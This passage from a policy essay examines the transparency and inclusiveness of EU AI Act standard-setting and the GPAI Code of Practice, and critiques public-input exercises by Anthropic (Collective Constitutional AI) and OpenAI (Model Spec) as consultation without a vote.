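CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who took part. The Commission defended this, arguing that a draft has no legal effect and that publication would harm the organisations' commercial interests, since they sell the finished standards. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

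Those are reasonable arguments for letting companies take part, but weaker ones for hiding what they proposed. Nobody outside the committee can check whether a draft changed after somebody objected. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thanked the Commission for its constructive engagement but wrote that important issues remained, including public access to agendas, minutes and the list of members. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

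### A deadline and a shortcut

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the committee missed both dates. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that CEN and CENELEC expected to keep working on them into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders".

A presentation in a Council of the EU document gives three reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, including different views takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. A commentary in the newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. For example, nobody had a proven measure of "sufficiently representative" data that JTC 21 could adopt.

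The committee could not reuse international standards as they were. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation, and found it unsuitable because it defines "risk" differently from the Act. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, such as a late product launch or a damaged reputation. The Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk well by insuring itself against lawsuits without making patients any safer.

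In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together. The officials' checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible. "Data shall be collected under varying weather conditions" would fail both requirements. Ruling out such wording makes consensus harder for the committee to reach, but more valuable.

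In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in. On 30 September they put new projects outside the Commission's request on hold, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. ETUC is the European trade union confederation, which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. Two weeks later the boards adopted a more controversial package, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes:

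1. A small group of experts who were already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups would see each draft for information and final comments.
3. Each draft would then go to public enquiry, where national bodies vote and anyone affected can comment.
4. If the result was positive, the standard would skip the usual second vote. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

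Several members of the committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several key people involved. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the process remained open because everyone could still comment during the enquiry.

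The fourth step is the most worrying for anyone outside the small group. Suppose the patients' group comments during the enquiry that a draft should require separate results for people over 80. Under the usual procedure, the committee would consider this comment before the final vote. Under the shortcut, the national bodies may approve the draft as it stands. In that case, the comment cannot affect the first version that takes effect, and a provider could rely on that version for years before a new one appears.

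In fairness to the boards, delaying a standard also does harm, because each provider then has to interpret the law alone, and patients have even less say in those interpretations.

Another issue of the ETUC newsletter reports that a later calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments, and that people in member countries can comment during an enquiry without belonging to their national standards body. A pedestrians' association, for example, could comment if it learns of the enquiry and can read the technical draft in time.

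### Where the standards stand

The committee has finished one of the standards the Commission asked for. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The standard specifies a quality management system, the procedures an organisation uses to control its own work. ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

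The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The other standards were still in development later that month, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

A company with an excellent quality management system could carefully set, check and record a target miss rate, and still choose one that patients would reject. The standards on data and accuracy bear more directly on disputes over whose risk counts, but they are among those still missing.

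### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. It instead refers developers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. The code has less legal force, since only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants registered, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after its deadline. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only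 to the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk".

This method is faster than a standards committee because nobody has to wait for opposition to end, but it places a lot of trust in the chairs. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that separate workshops gave the large developers better access to the chairs. The developers had a case for extra time because they would have to carry out the measures, but other participants did not hear the arguments made in those workshops and so could not answer them.

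The parties disagreed about at least three parts of the safety chapter, including which risks every developer must assess. The March draft moved large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of risks to consider, and civil society groups objected. The final compulsory list contains four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over any they find.

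Stakeholders also disagreed about outside testing. Developers had reasons to avoid it, such as cost, delay and the protection of secrets, while critics did not want developers to evaluate their own models. The final code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

The code lets each developer decide, within limits, how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explain why they are appropriate. At least one tier must be higher than any its current model has reached. The developer then compares the model with the criteria it has set, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

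Suppose two developers test how often their models can break into a well-defended company network. One requires further safeguards if the success rate is above 1%, and the other sets its limit at 10%. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would need further safeguards under the first developer's limit but not the second's. Both developers could comply with the code if they justify their limits well enough, although the owner of the network faces the same attack from either model.

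The code therefore sets an agreed procedure but no number. Omitting the number is defensible while nobody knows which capability makes a serious attack likely, because a fixed number could soon be wrong and hard to change. It also lets the company that profits from releasing a model choose the criterion for releasing it. The AI Office can question the company's justification, so the code's strictness in practice depends largely on what the office accepts. By contrast, Britain's law on automated vehicles sets the same comparison for every manufacturer, a careful and competent driver.

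Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and has the burden of showing in some other way that it does. Refusing to sign leaves a much clearer public record of dissent than an objection inside JTC 21.

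Signatories may still disagree about what they signed. Commitment 8 of the safety chapter requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal interpretation of these terms and a detailed checklist for them. It described them as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification. Such a document is useful, but it can settle questions that the original participants never discussed.

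### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public write one in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements about an issue and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so each person voted on only a small share of the statements. The software sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers kept statements that had support in both. They then merged duplicates and rewrote the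 remaining statements as principles.

The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own, by the researchers' estimate, and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. They trained one model on each text and found the two about equally good at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public wanted the resulting behaviour, because voters judged sentences rather than choosing between the finished models.

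Requiring support from both groups prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it leaves out principles on which they disagree. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, so the constitution contained no principle on this. Users will still ask questions where such a principle would matter, and the answers of a model trained on this constitution will then depend on its other training, which Anthropic chose.

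Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public one. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of disabled people. Anthropic alone decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, gives a fuller account of such work.

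OpenAI again recruited about 1,000 people, this time from 19 countries. About a third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored criteria for a good answer, and wrote their own criteria.

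OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by asking a language model to rank the same answers according to it. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement would be expected by chance. Four answers form six pairs, and two people who rank the answers at random will agree on three of the pairs on average. If OpenAI counted agreement in pairs, 80% means that a typical participant and the model put about five of the six in the same order. The average could also include a minority who mostly disagreed with the ranking. If 900 people agreed with it 85% of the time and the other 100 only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

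The comparison also depends on the language model. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the participants' agreement may therefore be with the people whose preferences trained the model, rather than with the document.

OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the document closer to the participants' views. In one method, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked them against the participants' explanations. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this. The researcher's method would be impractical with a million participants, because one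 person could not read all their responses.

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and also considered safety policy, other product plans and risks that do not show up in single conversations. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and set some aside. It was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the document, especially those that users and outside developers cannot override. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, one adopted change clarified the wording on political content.

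The same summary lists two preferences that OpenAI did not immediately adopt, for political content tailored to a particular audience and for erotica. OpenAI was concerned that somebody could use tailored political content to persuade people on a large scale. A participant ranking four answers to one person's request has no reason to think about a million such requests. Similarly, OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a model. LLMBase, a news aggregator, also reports persistent disagreement over content boundaries and politics.

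These are good reasons to hesitate, but they also show a weakness in the method. OpenAI chose questions that left out the wider risks, then cited those risks as a reason not to follow the answers. It could have told participants about the risks and asked them again. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

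A later post by OpenAI still names collective alignment among the ways of getting public feedback in which it is investing.

### Consultation without a vote

Critics have long argued that public consultation can make a decision look legitimate without giving anyone the power to change it. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on eight rungs. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism when nothing guarantees that the powerful will act on what they hear.

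This criticism applies to both exercises with the public. The participants could not put a subject on the agenda at OpenAI, block a change or appeal against a refusal. An organisation in JTC 21 can at least maintain its opposition, and a company can refuse to sign the Code of Practice. OpenAI partly accepts the criticism, listing legitimacy among the limits of its work because people may find a partly automated process hard to understand.

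Consultation can reveal disagreements that developers have missed, even if it gives nobody a vote. For example, the principle on disability rights came from the public and ended up in a working document. OpenAI's results also show where its rules and people's preferences diverge, which is more useful than a general impression that users are satisfied. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can look for a minority hidden in the 80%.

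I think that is enough to justify the exercises as research, but their results are not value consensus, because the participants never accepted a written statement. A developer that wanted consensus could go back to the same people with the proposed wording, its known risks and the reasons against it. It could also give them some power by promising beforehand to adopt any change that, say, three quarters of every large group still support. It would exempt a published list of safety rules from the vote, so that participants knew the limits of that power in advance.
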